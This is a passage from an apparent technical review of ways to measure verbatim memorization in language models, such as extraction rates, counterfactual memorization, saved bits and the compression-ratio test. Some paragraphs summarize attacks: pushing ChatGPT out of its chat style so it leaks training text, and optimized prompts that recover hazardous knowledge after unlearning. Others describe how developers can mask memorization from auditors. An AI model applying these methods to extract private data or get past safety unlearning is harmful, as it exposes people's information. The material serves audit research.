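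Their main experiment used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is in Pythia's training data, with a prefix and suffix of 50 tokens each. They used the common top-k sampling rule with k = 40, which at each step keeps only the 40 most probable tokens and draws from them in proportion to their probabilities. For Pythia 2.8B, 1.3% of the emails were extractable under the greedy test and 9.04% with unlimited samples. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

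Other researchers have found that sampling reveals more. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Tiwari and Suh (2025) in which randomized decoding nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

The greedy test can also overstate how much text users will extract. If extraction must have at least a 50% chance of success (p = 0.5), the probabilistic rate for Pythia 2.8B approaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts. At p = 0.999, it takes more than 169. The choice of test also changed the order of two models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar-sized model with the same training data, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of samples.

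With many samples, a model might produce a text by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested for this by running the procedure on emails that Pythia had not trained on. With p = 0.9 and 500,000 samples, 0.3% of these emails counted as extractable, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The gap supports the measure, but it doesn't establish how high the probability must be to show that the model memorized a particular text.

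They deliberately leave n and p for the user to choose, because a single leaked phone number may be serious while a stock phrase is not. Later researchers often set a minimum for q instead, commonly 0.001, or one success per thousand samples. This is a demanding standard for a 50-token passage, because the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be at least 0.87. The passage can also contain at most nine tokens that are not the model's first choice, because each of those has a probability of at most one half, and (1/2)¹⁰ is already below 0.001.

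A passage can pass the greedy test and fail this one. If each of its 50 tokens is the model's first choice with a probability of 0.8, greedy decoding reproduces the passage, but q is about 0.000014. Neither test alone can settle whether such a passage is memorized, since a predictable text and a weakly memorized one could both score this way.

### Counting near-copies

All of these definitions require an exact match, so a copy that differs by one comma fails. Satvaty and colleagues describe how Ippolito and others had earlier accepted any output above a chosen similarity score instead. This could double the measured amount of memorization, although some outputs scored above the threshold when people would not consider them memorized, and others scored below it when people would.

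Combining this idea with probabilities is straightforward to define and very hard to compute. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of every continuation within a fixed distance ε of the target:

near-verbatim probability = Σ P(v | prefix), over all v with distance(v, target) ≤ ε

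They measure Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They mostly set ε to 5 for a 50-token suffix. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to the exact-match probability.

The difficulty is that there are too many continuations to list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling avoids listing them, but a reliable estimate near the 0.001 threshold takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

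Cooper and colleagues use a version of beam search. At each step, it extends every partial continuation by its most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable continuations overall. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that lie within the allowed distance of the original. Since the search may have dropped some near-copies, the total is a lower bound on the probability of generating one. The method works well for memorized text because the probable continuations cluster around the original, and it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

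For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the model Llama 1 13B reproduced the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%. The probability of a copy within five edits was at least 71.6%. They also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from its Wikipedia training data, with the usual 50 tokens of prefix and suffix. The share of passages that counted as extractable depended heavily on the definition:

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
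|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 per sample | 1.42% | 2.57% |

All four cells use the same model and passages, but the highest rate is more than four times the lowest. The 0.74% greedy rate reported earlier for this model came from a different Wikipedia sample. Rates for Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff stayed close to zero, so the looser definitions did not simply count more lucky guesses as memorization.

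The gap is larger for famous text. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only if near-copies were accepted, compared with 76 for Llama 2 7B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact text had zero probability under the sampling rule because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 most probable. Across all 1,606, the probability of a near-copy averaged 8.6% and reached 86.3%. The near-copies typically differed from the original in trivial ways, such as a space after a dash.

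An exact-match test and ACR would therefore miss many passages that most readers would call copied. But allowing five edits in fifty tokens could hide a changed name or phone number, so a tester who cares about such details would need a stricter rule.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies both the exact and the near-copy definitions to diffusion language models, which need not generate text from left to right. For these models, the tester multiplies together the probabilities of the tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills in that token.

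### When a developer hides the text

The remaining objection from Schwarzschild and colleagues is that a developer can hide memorization by telling the model to refuse or by filtering its output. A tester with the weights can partly answer this by computing the probability of the passage without the instruction or filter. The instruction doesn't change the weights, so it cannot affect this measurement.

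The answer is only partial because a developer can also retrain the model. This may lower the probability of a passage below any chosen threshold without removing it. Similarly, the attempt to make Llama 2 forget *Harry Potter* made correct answers less probable but left them ahead of wrong ones. The rescaling that Schwarzschild and colleagues warn of takes less work. If it lowers each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9, the probability of a 50-token passage falls from about 60% to 0.5%, while greedy decoding still reproduces it exactly. A tester who suspects rescaling should also report the greedy result, which would not change.

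Outsiders studying a closed product usually have neither its weights nor its training data and must work from its outputs alone. Nasr and colleagues first tried ordinary prompting on ChatGPT and found that only 0.02% of the generated tokens belonged to 50-token copies of known web text, compared with 0.85% for a model from the same company without chat training. They then found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its conversational style, which undid the apparent benefit of chat training. ChatGPT produced training text at about 150 times the earlier rate, and $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct examples.

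To verify these, they searched nine terabytes of public web text for matches, so they would have missed any source that was private or absent from that text, and the true number is probably higher. Researchers have since extracted much longer passages from later products. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports a near-copy of 9,070 continuous words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 821 from GPT-4.1 for the same book. GPT-4.1 may have memorized less, or its safeguards may have blocked more, and the outputs alone are not enough to tell which.

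## Definitions that compare against a model that never saw the text

Hayes and colleagues counted extractable emails in Pythia and ran the same count on emails the model had never seen, to find out how often extraction succeeds without memorization. Another family of definitions keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Under these definitions, a model has memorized a text to the extent that training on the text made the model better at predicting it.

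### Training with and without the text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training document x as

mem(x) = E[score(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[score(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random subset of the training data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. E is an average over the choice of S and the randomness of training. The score is per-token accuracy, the share of tokens in x that the model ranks first when given the true text before them. If models trained on x get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without x get 35% right, mem(x) is 0.55.

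The formula comes from Vitaly Feldman's 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which applied it to classifiers and the labels they learn. Feldman argued that natural data has a long tail of rare cases. A learner trained on only one example of a rare kind has too little to generalize from, so its best chance of labeling later examples of that kind correctly is to memorize the one it has. If so, high accuracy requires some memorization.

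Training two models, one with x and one without, does not give a usable estimate, because the randomness of a single training run hides the effect of one document. Every document would also need its own pair of models. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 models for each of three datasets (news articles, general web text and Wikipedia), each on a random quarter of the dataset's roughly two million documents. About 100 of the 400 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not, so the same models could score every document in the set. When they split the models into separate groups, about 100 models per group were enough for the groups' rankings of documents to agree closely.

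The highest scores went to unusual text, such as articles in capital letters, tables, recipes and pages that mix languages. One all-capitals news item scored 0.65. Reports of specific events scored lower, with one at 0.28, and templated text scored lower still. Two nearly identical notices about stock options both scored 0.036, since a model that has seen many such notices can predict a new one. The hardest documents also scored low, because even models trained on them failed to learn them.

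These models were small, with about 112 million weights, and were trained for 60 passes over their data, although they began to overfit after about five. The size of their scores probably doesn't carry over to a large model that sees most of its data once.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models to trace where predictions came from, by measuring how much training on one document improved accuracy on another. The improvement was largest when the two documents were near-copies and smaller when they were separate reports of the same event.

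The main difficulty with this definition is duplicated text. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). Suppose a text occurs in ten documents and each model trains on a random quarter of the data. A model trained without one of those documents has only a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹) of having trained without the other nine, so nearly all the "unexposed" models have trained on the text. The *Hamlet* line would score close to zero, although it counts as memorized under ACR.

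Zhang and colleagues intend this, because they want to filter out common knowledge and stock phrases. Their score measures what this particular document contributed. Testing whether the weights store the text at all needs a comparison model that has seen neither the text nor any near-duplicate of it.

### The cost of the missing model

Schwarzschild and colleagues object to the cost of retraining. Sharing 400 models across all documents greatly reduces the cost per document, but nobody is going to train a frontier model 400 times. Counterfactual memorization is also an average over the models a training procedure could produce, while a court or regulator is usually concerned with one finished model.

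Researchers can reduce the number of training runs by using each one for several experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens, of which they had altered 1.8% to serve ten experiments at once. The original OLMo-2-1B served as the unexposed model for all ten. In one experiment, they planted the answers to benchmark questions in the training data. Questions planted four times raised the model's score by about one percentage point, and questions planted 144 times raised it by 19 percentage points. In another, they planted short marker strings and found that strings of rare tokens were the easiest to memorize. They also tested for interference between the experiments and found it negligible.

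This makes controlled comparison practical for models of up to 2.7 billion weights, the largest trained in the study. The method is useful for learning how memorization works in general. But the experimenter has to choose the texts before training starts, so it can't determine whether a finished commercial model has memorized a particular novel.

Another reply uses the finished model as its own reference. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, start from the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe." A model may give "John Doe" a high probability there only because the name is a common placeholder. They therefore split a training passage into a prefix p and a suffix s and require two things:

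P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The main experiments used 5,000 prefixes. A common name is fairly probable after many prefixes, so its ratio is low. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

Tiwari and colleagues found that, for the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55–90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest when the suffix was a four-token name. Even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% were common in this sense. The researchers also compared their ratio with counterfactual memorization on 50 passages, using a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and found a correlation of 0.71. Measuring counterfactual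 memorization for those passages required 50 retrained models, which shows why they wanted a substitute.

A correlation of 0.71 in a small model is encouraging but leaves plenty of disagreement about individual passages, and the ratio is described as a proxy for ranking. The threshold n is the average ratio over suffixes known to be easy to predict, so some of those suffixes will lie above it. The ratio also fails to account for one kind of inference. If p is the numbers from 1 to 50 and s is the numbers from 51 to 100, a model that can count will give s a high probability after p and a very low one after random prefixes. The ratio will then be very large even if the model has memorized nothing.

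### Memorization as saved bits

The most direct replacement for retraining is a reference model, a separate model that did not see the target. The comparison is easiest to state in bits. A model that gives a text y the probability P(y) can be used to encode y in about

L(y) = −log₂ P(y)

bits, its code length. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the code length is a sum with one term per token. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a token with a probability of 1/8 costs three, and a token the model is certain of costs nothing. Perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is to a model, is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token.

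A short code alone is weak evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that language models are good general-purpose compressors, so code length mostly separates text that reads like ordinary English from text that does not. Subtracting the cost under a reference model R answers this objection:

saved bits = L_R(y) − L_M(y)

Each of the fifty tokens in the invented passage has a probability of 0.9 under M, so M needs 0.152 bits to encode each token and 7.6 bits to encode the passage. A reference model that needs 3 bits per token for ordinary prose would need 150 bits. M therefore saves about 142 bits, which means it assigns the passage a probability about 2¹⁴² times as high as the reference model does.

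Luck can't explain a saving of that size. If a text were a random draw from the reference model, any other model fixed in advance would have at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of saving k or more bits on it, because a model's probabilities over all possible texts cannot add up to more than 1. But real prose is not a draw from the reference model, and M may save bits because it is better at predicting English. If M needs only 2 bits per token for prose it has never seen, it would save 50 bits on a fifty-token passage without having memorized it, which leaves about 92 of the 142 bits as evidence of memorization. The tester can estimate how many bits to subtract by running both models on matched controls, texts of the same kind and length that neither model has seen.

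Saved bits can reveal memorization that extraction would miss. If every token has a probability of 0.4 under M, the passage takes 66 bits to encode, and sampling would reproduce it about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Yet M still saves 84 bits compared with the reference model, or 34 after the allowance for being a better model, which suggests that training left some trace of the passage. Whether such a trace counts as a "copy" is a legal question.

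A weak reference model makes text look memorized even when it isn't, but a strong one has probably trained on much of the same web text. If it has memorized the target text too, the saving in prompt length disappears. For a famous book, it may be hard to find a capable model that wasn't trained on a copy.

### How many bits a weight can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on this subtraction. It divides the information a model holds about its training data into *generalization*, which is information about the process that produced the data, such as the regularities of English, and *unintended memorization*, which is information about the particular dataset. A reference model stands in for the process, so the number of bits that M saves beyond the reference model measures unintended memorization. Unlike counterfactual memorization,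 this measure gives a number for a single trained model.

To measure how much a model can hold, they trained models on random strings, which have no regularities to learn, so every bit a model saves on such a string must come from having stored it. As the dataset grows, the total number of saved bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity. For GPT-type models, this is about 3.6 bits per weight. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate.

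They then trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on ordinary text, in datasets of increasing size. As the datasets grew, the models memorized until their capacity was full. With still larger datasets, unintended memorization fell and generalization grew.

At a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that averages 0.002 bits per token, or a tenth of a bit for a fifty-token passage. A difference that small cannot be detected against the natural variation between passages. Morris and colleagues extrapolate this way from their smaller models and conclude that membership tests based on a model's probabilities cannot reliably identify an average training text in a large modern model.

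That conclusion is about averages, and models do not spread their capacity evenly. The first *Harry Potter* novel has roughly 100,000 tokens. At 3 bits per token, storing it in full would take 300,000 bits, about a millionth of what a model with 70 billion weights could hold at 3.6 bits each. A model therefore has enough capacity to store a much-copied book nearly word for word, as Llama 3.1 70B evidently did, but not enough to store most of its training data that way.

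The rate of 3.6 bits comes from random strings and fairly small models, so applying it to a model with 70 billion weights is an extrapolation.

### A language whose best predictor is known

For natural text, nobody knows how short a code could be if it relied only on general knowledge, so any choice of reference model is open to dispute. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented language of 60 tokens, divided into six categories of ten (A, B, C, D, E and U). Each string has one token from each category, in the order ABCDE with the U token first or last. This gives two million grammatical strings, all equally likely.

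A naive model that knows nothing gives each of the 60 tokens the same probability at every position, so a string costs

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but has no idea which strings were in the training data, needs one bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 for each token:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

Generalization can therefore save at most 14.51 bits. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits per training string on average, the difference can only come from information about which strings it was trained on.

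The training data contained half of all the grammatical strings, and the held-out strings used combinations of A to E that never occurred in training. Early in training, the average number of bits needed to encode a string fell towards 20.93 for both groups in all three model sizes. In the smallest model, it stayed close to that figure. In the two larger models, it later fell below 20.93 for the trained strings and rose above it for the held-out strings. In the largest, almost every trained string eventually took fewer bits than almost every held-out one.

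The two groups had to move in opposite directions, since a model that shifts probability onto the strings it has seen must take it from others. The possible gain was also tiny, because a model that had memorized the full list of a million training strings would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits for each, exactly one bit less than the perfect generalizer. The experiment could detect such a small effect because its baseline was exact. In the invented fifty-token passage above, a one-bit effect would be undetectable because we don't know whether English takes 2 bits per token or 3.

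Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the account in which models memorize first and start generalizing only when they run out of capacity. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because they followed a model through training on a fixed dataset, whereas Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes. A model with spare capacity could learn the grammar first, then memorize the strings, and so count as heavily memorizing in Morris and colleagues' comparison. Wang and colleagues' models were also very small, with at most four layers, and the grammar was perfectly regular, which favours early generalization.

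### Why a single text is hard to score

Several researchers have tried to predict memorization from the text itself, without using the model's probabilities, on the theory that compressible text is easier to memorize. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, tested this on open models whose training data is public. They gave each model 100 tokens of a training passage and counted the edits needed to turn the 50 tokens it generated next into the true ones, from 0 for a perfect copy to 50. They excluded passages where the answer largely repeated the prompt.

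Across 240,000 individual passages, the number of edits correlated only weakly, at about 0.6, with the passage's entropy (a measure of how varied its tokens are). Huang and colleagues explain that an entropy estimated from a single passage is mostly noise, because fifty tokens cover only about a thousandth of a vocabulary of 50,000.

They then pooled all the passages that needed the same number of edits and computed one entropy for each pool. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.97 on the four models they highlight, which range from 70 million to 13 billion weights. The passages that the models reproduced best had the lowest entropy. For OLMo 2 7B, the perfectly reproduced passages contained only about a thousand different tokens in total.

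Part of that jump comes from pooling itself, which averages out the differences between passages and leaves about fifty points to correlate. The correlation between pools can therefore be 0.95 even if predictions for individual passages are poor. Huang and colleagues accept that their measure cannot score a single text.

The more serious problem is that the correlation was 0.965 on questions published after OLMo 2's training, as high as on the training data. In one case, the model nearly matched the expected continuation because both consisted of repeated zeros. The relation therefore describes how easy a text is to continue, which is the factor a reference model is meant to subtract.

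Huang and colleagues found that the fitted line tends to start lower for unseen data, and they used this to guess whether a model had trained on a whole dataset. The method was right for eight of ten datasets, but it wrongly flagged two of the five that the model had not trained on. That false positive rate is high for evidence in a court case.

### Whether rescaling defeats the measure

Schwarzschild and colleagues call perplexity "sensitive and hackable", partly because a developer can raise a text's code length by rescaling the model's probabilities. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that code length depends on this scaling, usually called the temperature.

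Raising the temperature can greatly increase the number of bits needed to encode a memorized passage. Suppose a model gives each token of the passage a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100 other tokens. Doubling the temperature means taking the square root of every probability and dividing by the new total, which lowers 0.99 to about 0.5. Encoding fifty such tokens then takes 50 bits instead of 0.7. If encoding them with the reference model takes 150 bits, the difference is still 100 bits, but a higher temperature would reduce it further.

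A tester who can see every probability can undo this exactly by squaring each one and dividing by the sum of the squares. The tester would not know the developer's temperature, but could try a range of them on ordinary unseen text and keep the one that gives the shortest codes, since a sensible model of English should not be needlessly uncertain about English. Simple rescaling is therefore a weak objection when the tester has the weights, which Schwarzschild and colleagues' search for short prompts also required.

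A developer could also flatten the probabilities only when the model is processing a particular book. No single correction would reverse this, but the flattening would not affect greedy tests, including ACR. It would also be easy to notice, because the model would assign the book a far lower probability than matched controls of the same kind.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that small changes to the weights upset perplexity, but the experiment they cite changed only the system prompt. Their *Harry Potter* experiment is more informative, and it favours the measure they reject. Unlearning made the correct answers less probable, so a fixed cut-off on perplexity could have reported it as a success. But comparing correct answers with wrong ones still showed what the model had kept, because a statistical test put the odds of the remaining gap arising by chance at less than one in a trillion.

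## Whether the prompt itself can supply the text

The case for ACR depends on the inference that if a prompt shorter than a text makes the model write that text, whatever the prompt lacked must have come from the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that an optimized prompt can elicit any output, including text the model never saw in training, so their argument rests entirely on the prompt's length. The inference fails if a prompt can be shorter than a text and still contain everything the model needs to write it.

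### A remark made after the cutoff

The most direct test, which Cooper and colleagues ran on Llama 2 13B, gave ratios of 1.21 for Wayne Gretzky's line and 1.05 for Jalen Brunson's remark (a 22-token prompt for 23 tokens). Brunson said that people may imagine the "worst possible scenario" as long as they then "go do something about it." He was speaking after a comeback in the 2026 NBA Finals, about three years after Llama 2 came out, so the model cannot have memorized the remark. Someone who looked only at the ratio and did not know when he said it would conclude that the model had.

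ACR requires the model to produce the target exactly under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues used a different rule, partly because prompts that the original code marked as successful often failed when the model generated text. They accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the probabilities of the target's tokens was at least 0.9. For 23 tokens, the whole sentence then has a probability of at least 0.9²³, or about 9%. Up to three of the tokens could still be the model's second choice, since three tokens with probabilities near one half lower the sentence's probability only to about 12.5%. Greedy decoding might therefore miss Brunson's remark even with the prompt they found. They showed that a shorter prompt can make an unseen sentence fairly likely, which is slightly weaker than an ACR above 1 in the original sense.

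It is also a single check that compares only two sentences, and the margin for Brunson is one token. Cooper and colleagues conclude only that a ratio above 1 is not enough to show memorization, not that Llama 2 failed to memorize the Gretzky line. One counterexample can support their conclusion, because the argument for a threshold of 1 assumes that unseen text never exceeds it.

A result in the original ACR paper supports the same conclusion. Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase their 100 famous quotations and ran the search on the paraphrases with Pythia-1.4B. The average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68, and the share with a ratio above 1 fell from 47% to 11%. They take the drop as evidence that ACR measures memorization of exact wording, which seems right. But 11% of the paraphrases still counted as memorized, even though ChatGPT wrote them after Pythia's training data had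 been collected. Some of these may have kept nearly all of the original wording, which would make them near-duplicates of training text, but any others are false positives.

### Words of the target inside the prompt

The prompt for Brunson's remark mixes stray Chinese and Cyrillic characters with the words "You", "allowed", "worst", "think", "THEN", "go", "do", "about", "possible" and "scenario" from the remark. It mostly leaves out "to", "the", "but", "have" and "it", and a model that has learned English grammar can fill in these small words without having seen the sentence before. By contrast, the Gretzky prompt shares no words with its target.

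ACR excludes outright copying, since a prompt that repeats its whole target has a ratio below 1. But a prompt that copies only the hard-to-guess words can be shorter than its target, and neither the definition nor the search rules out such a prompt.

Some prompts in the ACR paper also contain parts of the text they reproduce. The *Hamlet* prompt contains "TOBE", the two-token prompt for "Imperfection is beauty" is "Iron imper", and the short prompt for Dumbledore's remark contains "Harry", a word from the remark. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found the same pattern in *Talking Nonsense* when they optimized 20-token prompts for several hundred ordinary sentences. The prompt for a sentence asking for help announcing a "unique new product" contained "unique", "NEW", "product" and the misspelling "announaching".

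Cooper and colleagues suggest charging for the overlap. Their version of the ratio is

|y| / (|x*| + λo)

where o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the price of each one. With λ = 0, it is the original ACR. If the ten words in Brunson's prompt count as one token each, his ratio becomes 23 / (22 + 10λ), which falls below 1 as soon as λ exceeds 0.1. If "TOBE" counts as two reused tokens, the *Hamlet* ratio becomes 12 / (4 + 2λ) and stays above 1 until λ reaches 4. The Gretzky ratio does not change at all. For these three lines, almost any sensible price gives the answer one would want.

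Cooper and colleagues suggest the penalty but have not tested it. It would need a careful rule for what counts as reuse. "TO" and "To" are different tokens, so a count of identical tokens could find no overlap in the *Hamlet* prompt. Prompts can also hint at a target without using its words. One of Cherepanova and Zou's targets describes Hennepin Avenue as a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, and the prompt that produced it contained both "Minnesota" and "Road in". The penalty would apply to "Minnesota" but not to "Road", even though "Road" also hints at the target.

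The two-token count for "Iron imper" also leaves out the fixed instruction to give a famous quote. By a rough count, the quotation has 25 to 30 tokens and the instruction adds about six to the prompt, so the ratio would fall from more than 12 to a little over 3. The instruction helps by limiting the answer to famous quotations, and "imper" then supplies the first letters. A hint that small would be enough only if the model had stored the quotation, so this is still decent evidence of memorization, but weaker than the published ratio suggests.

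### How much a short prompt can hold

A prompt that shares no words with its target can still carry information about it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Llama 2's, each token can carry up to about 15 bits, so the 22 tokens of Brunson's prompt could hold up to about 329 bits.

Figures for Llama 3.1 8B in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) work out to about 3 bits per token for book text the model has not memorized. Short sentences need somewhat more, since there is no earlier text to narrow down the opening words. At 4 bits per token, Brunson's remark needs 92 bits, less than a third of what its prompt could hold. It would exceed the prompt's capacity only if it needed more than 14 bits per token, and only text that is close to random needs that much.

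If a prompt token can carry 15 bits and a token of ordinary English needs 4, a prompt could in principle supply the entire text on its own up to a text-to-prompt length ratio of roughly 3.75 (15/4). This limit is well above the usual threshold of 1 and about twice the threshold that the SMAZ compression program would set.

Real searches don't get near that capacity. The random strings that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested on Pythia-1.4B had an average ratio of 0.21, so the search used almost five prompt tokens for each token of output. A random token from Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so each prompt token supplied only about 3 bits. But 3 bits per prompt token is nearly enough to bring an ordinary sentence to a ratio of 1, and a somewhat larger model or a better search could make up the difference. Brunson's prompt would have had to supply only about 4 bits per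 token. The estimate is crude, and the unseen news sentences had an average ratio of 0.40 on the same model, which is lower than it predicts.

### Why random strings always pass

Schwarzschild and colleagues used random strings as one of two checks against false positives, and never found a prompt shorter than the random string it was meant to reproduce. A counting argument shows that they were very unlikely to find one, whatever the model had memorized.

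Let V be the size of the vocabulary and n the length of the target. The number of prompts with fewer than n tokens, including the empty one, is

1 + V + V² + … + Vⁿ⁻¹ = (Vⁿ − 1) / (V − 1)

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has a single output, so each can account for at most one string of n tokens. There are Vⁿ such strings. The share that any shorter prompt can produce is therefore less than

1 / (V − 1)

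For Pythia, at most about one random string in 50,000 can be reproduced by a prompt shorter than itself. Even a perfect search over 100 random strings would therefore have less than a one in 500 chance of finding such a prompt for any of them. This bound holds however much of its training data the model has memorized. Testing random strings can still catch an error in the search code, such as a prompt wrongly marked as successful, but it cannot show whether a ratio above 1 indicates memorization.

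The bound also doesn't rule out shorter prompts for ordinary sentences, because these are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 2³⁴⁴ strings of 23 tokens, and the bound allows up to about 2³²⁹ of them to have a shorter prompt. At 4 bits per token, only around 2⁹² of the strings read like plausible English, so all of those could have a shorter prompt without violating the bound. Of the two checks, only the one on Associated Press sentences therefore gives meaningful evidence, and Schwarzschild and colleagues ran it only on small Pythia models.

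### When a prompt may carry the answers

In 2025, Feng and colleagues raised the same worry about a related test for hazardous knowledge that a model still holds after unlearning. The tester optimizes one string of 100 tokens and puts it in front of every question. In an attack by Łucki and others, such a string raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on fewer than 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions, although they had optimized it on fewer than ten questions.

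Feng and colleagues compare the information in the correct answers with the amount the 100-token string can hold. Each answer is one of four letters, which takes two bits, so the correct answers take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The string can hold about 100 × 15 = 1,500 bits. They conclude that they cannot tell from the test whether the string revived knowledge left in the model or supplied that knowledge itself.

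Their estimate is on the high side, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. A string that encoded 520 answers and left the model to guess the rest would also reach 55%, and would need only 1,040 bits. On the other hand, a string optimized on fewer than ten questions could contain the other answers only if they came from a model that knew them. This is possible here, because the attack also pushes the unlearned model's internal activity towards that of the original model.

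To test whether a prompt can carry knowledge from one model to another, Feng and colleagues overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to the biology questions. They then optimized a prefix on this copy, using seven questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They plausibly interpret this as a sign that the prompt injected knowledge. But the original model already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the prefix may partly have helped it use what it knew or answer in the right format. Optimizing a prefix in the same way on the original model would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a 14-point gain is too large for a tester to assume that optimized prompts only uncover what a model already knows.

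Feng and colleagues recommend that testers disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may put into the model. They also advise treating a text that still counts as memorized under ACR as proof that unlearning failed. These two recommendations conflict, at least when the ratio is only slightly above 1. By their method of counting, the prompt for Brunson's remark could put 329 bits into the model, while the sentence needed about 92.

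### Prompts made of free vectors

The problem is much worse for soft prompts, which replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the search can set freely. Kuratov and colleagues point out that a vector of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 32,768 bits, compared with about 15 to 17 for a real token.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects an audit. They counted how many soft tokens they had to add to a question to get the exact answer, using Llama 2 7B and the TOFU profiles of invented authors. The model trained on the profiles needed 2.95 on average, and the model that had never seen them needed 3.07. Models put through one of seven unlearning methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, so an auditor could not use this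 test to distinguish a model that had memorized the answers from one that had unlearned them or never seen them.

They then tried strings of random characters, which no training set would contain. One soft token was enough to reproduce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400, the longest they had the computing power to test. Each character was one of 94, so 150 of them contain about 980 bits. A prompt would need at least 66 real tokens to encode that much.

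Longer texts work as well. Kuratov and colleagues optimized one vector for each text and measured how long a text Llama 3.1 8B could then reproduce with at least 99% of its tokens correct:

| Text | Longest text, in tokens | Information supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Old books, probably in the training data | 1,568 | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 bits |
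| Random words | 792 | 4,541 bits |

The last column is the number of bits that the vector saved compared with the model's unaided predictions. This number hardly varies, so the information in a text limits the method more than its length does. The method can reproduce prose about twice as long as a list of random words because the model's general knowledge of English supplies the rest of the information. It worked as well on the unseen fan fiction as on the books, so the test did not indicate which texts had been in the training data.

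Kuratov and colleagues' 99% accuracy overstates how well the model reproduces text by itself, because they gave it the correct preceding tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with greedy decoding, where a wrong token affects everything after it. Llama 3.1 8B then got only 40% of tokens right on average, and the errors tended to fall on the first two tokens. The researchers fixed this by extending the target one token at a time and optimizing the vector again after each addition. One vector then reproduced 1,438 tokens exactly, on average. If the vector counts as a one-token prompt, the average ACR would be 1,438 whether or not the model had seen the text.

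The early version of the ACR paper was therefore right to exclude soft prompts. Anyone who uses the later ratio, which is based on sparse soft prompts, should first check how high that ratio gets on texts the model cannot have seen.

Real tokens can carry much less information. Chen and colleagues note that optimized prompts made of real tokens are weaker at eliciting text, which might make them more suitable for auditing. Their results therefore do not carry over directly to ACR. They do show that a sufficiently informative input will make a model produce almost any output, and that an exact match alone is no evidence about the weights.

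### How far above 1 a ratio has to be

The best defence of ACR is that a prompt's capacity grows only with its length, so a prompt cannot contain the information in a text many times longer than itself. The table applies the same assumptions to four cases, with 4 bits for each token of the target and 15 for each token of the prompt. The last case is the invented example of a 50-token prompt that produces 300 tokens of a book.

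| Target | Tokens in target | Tokens in prompt | ACR | Bits the target needs | Most bits the prompt can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunson's remark | 23 | 22 | 1.05 | 92 | 329 |
| Gretzky's line | 17 | 14 | 1.21 | 68 | 210 |
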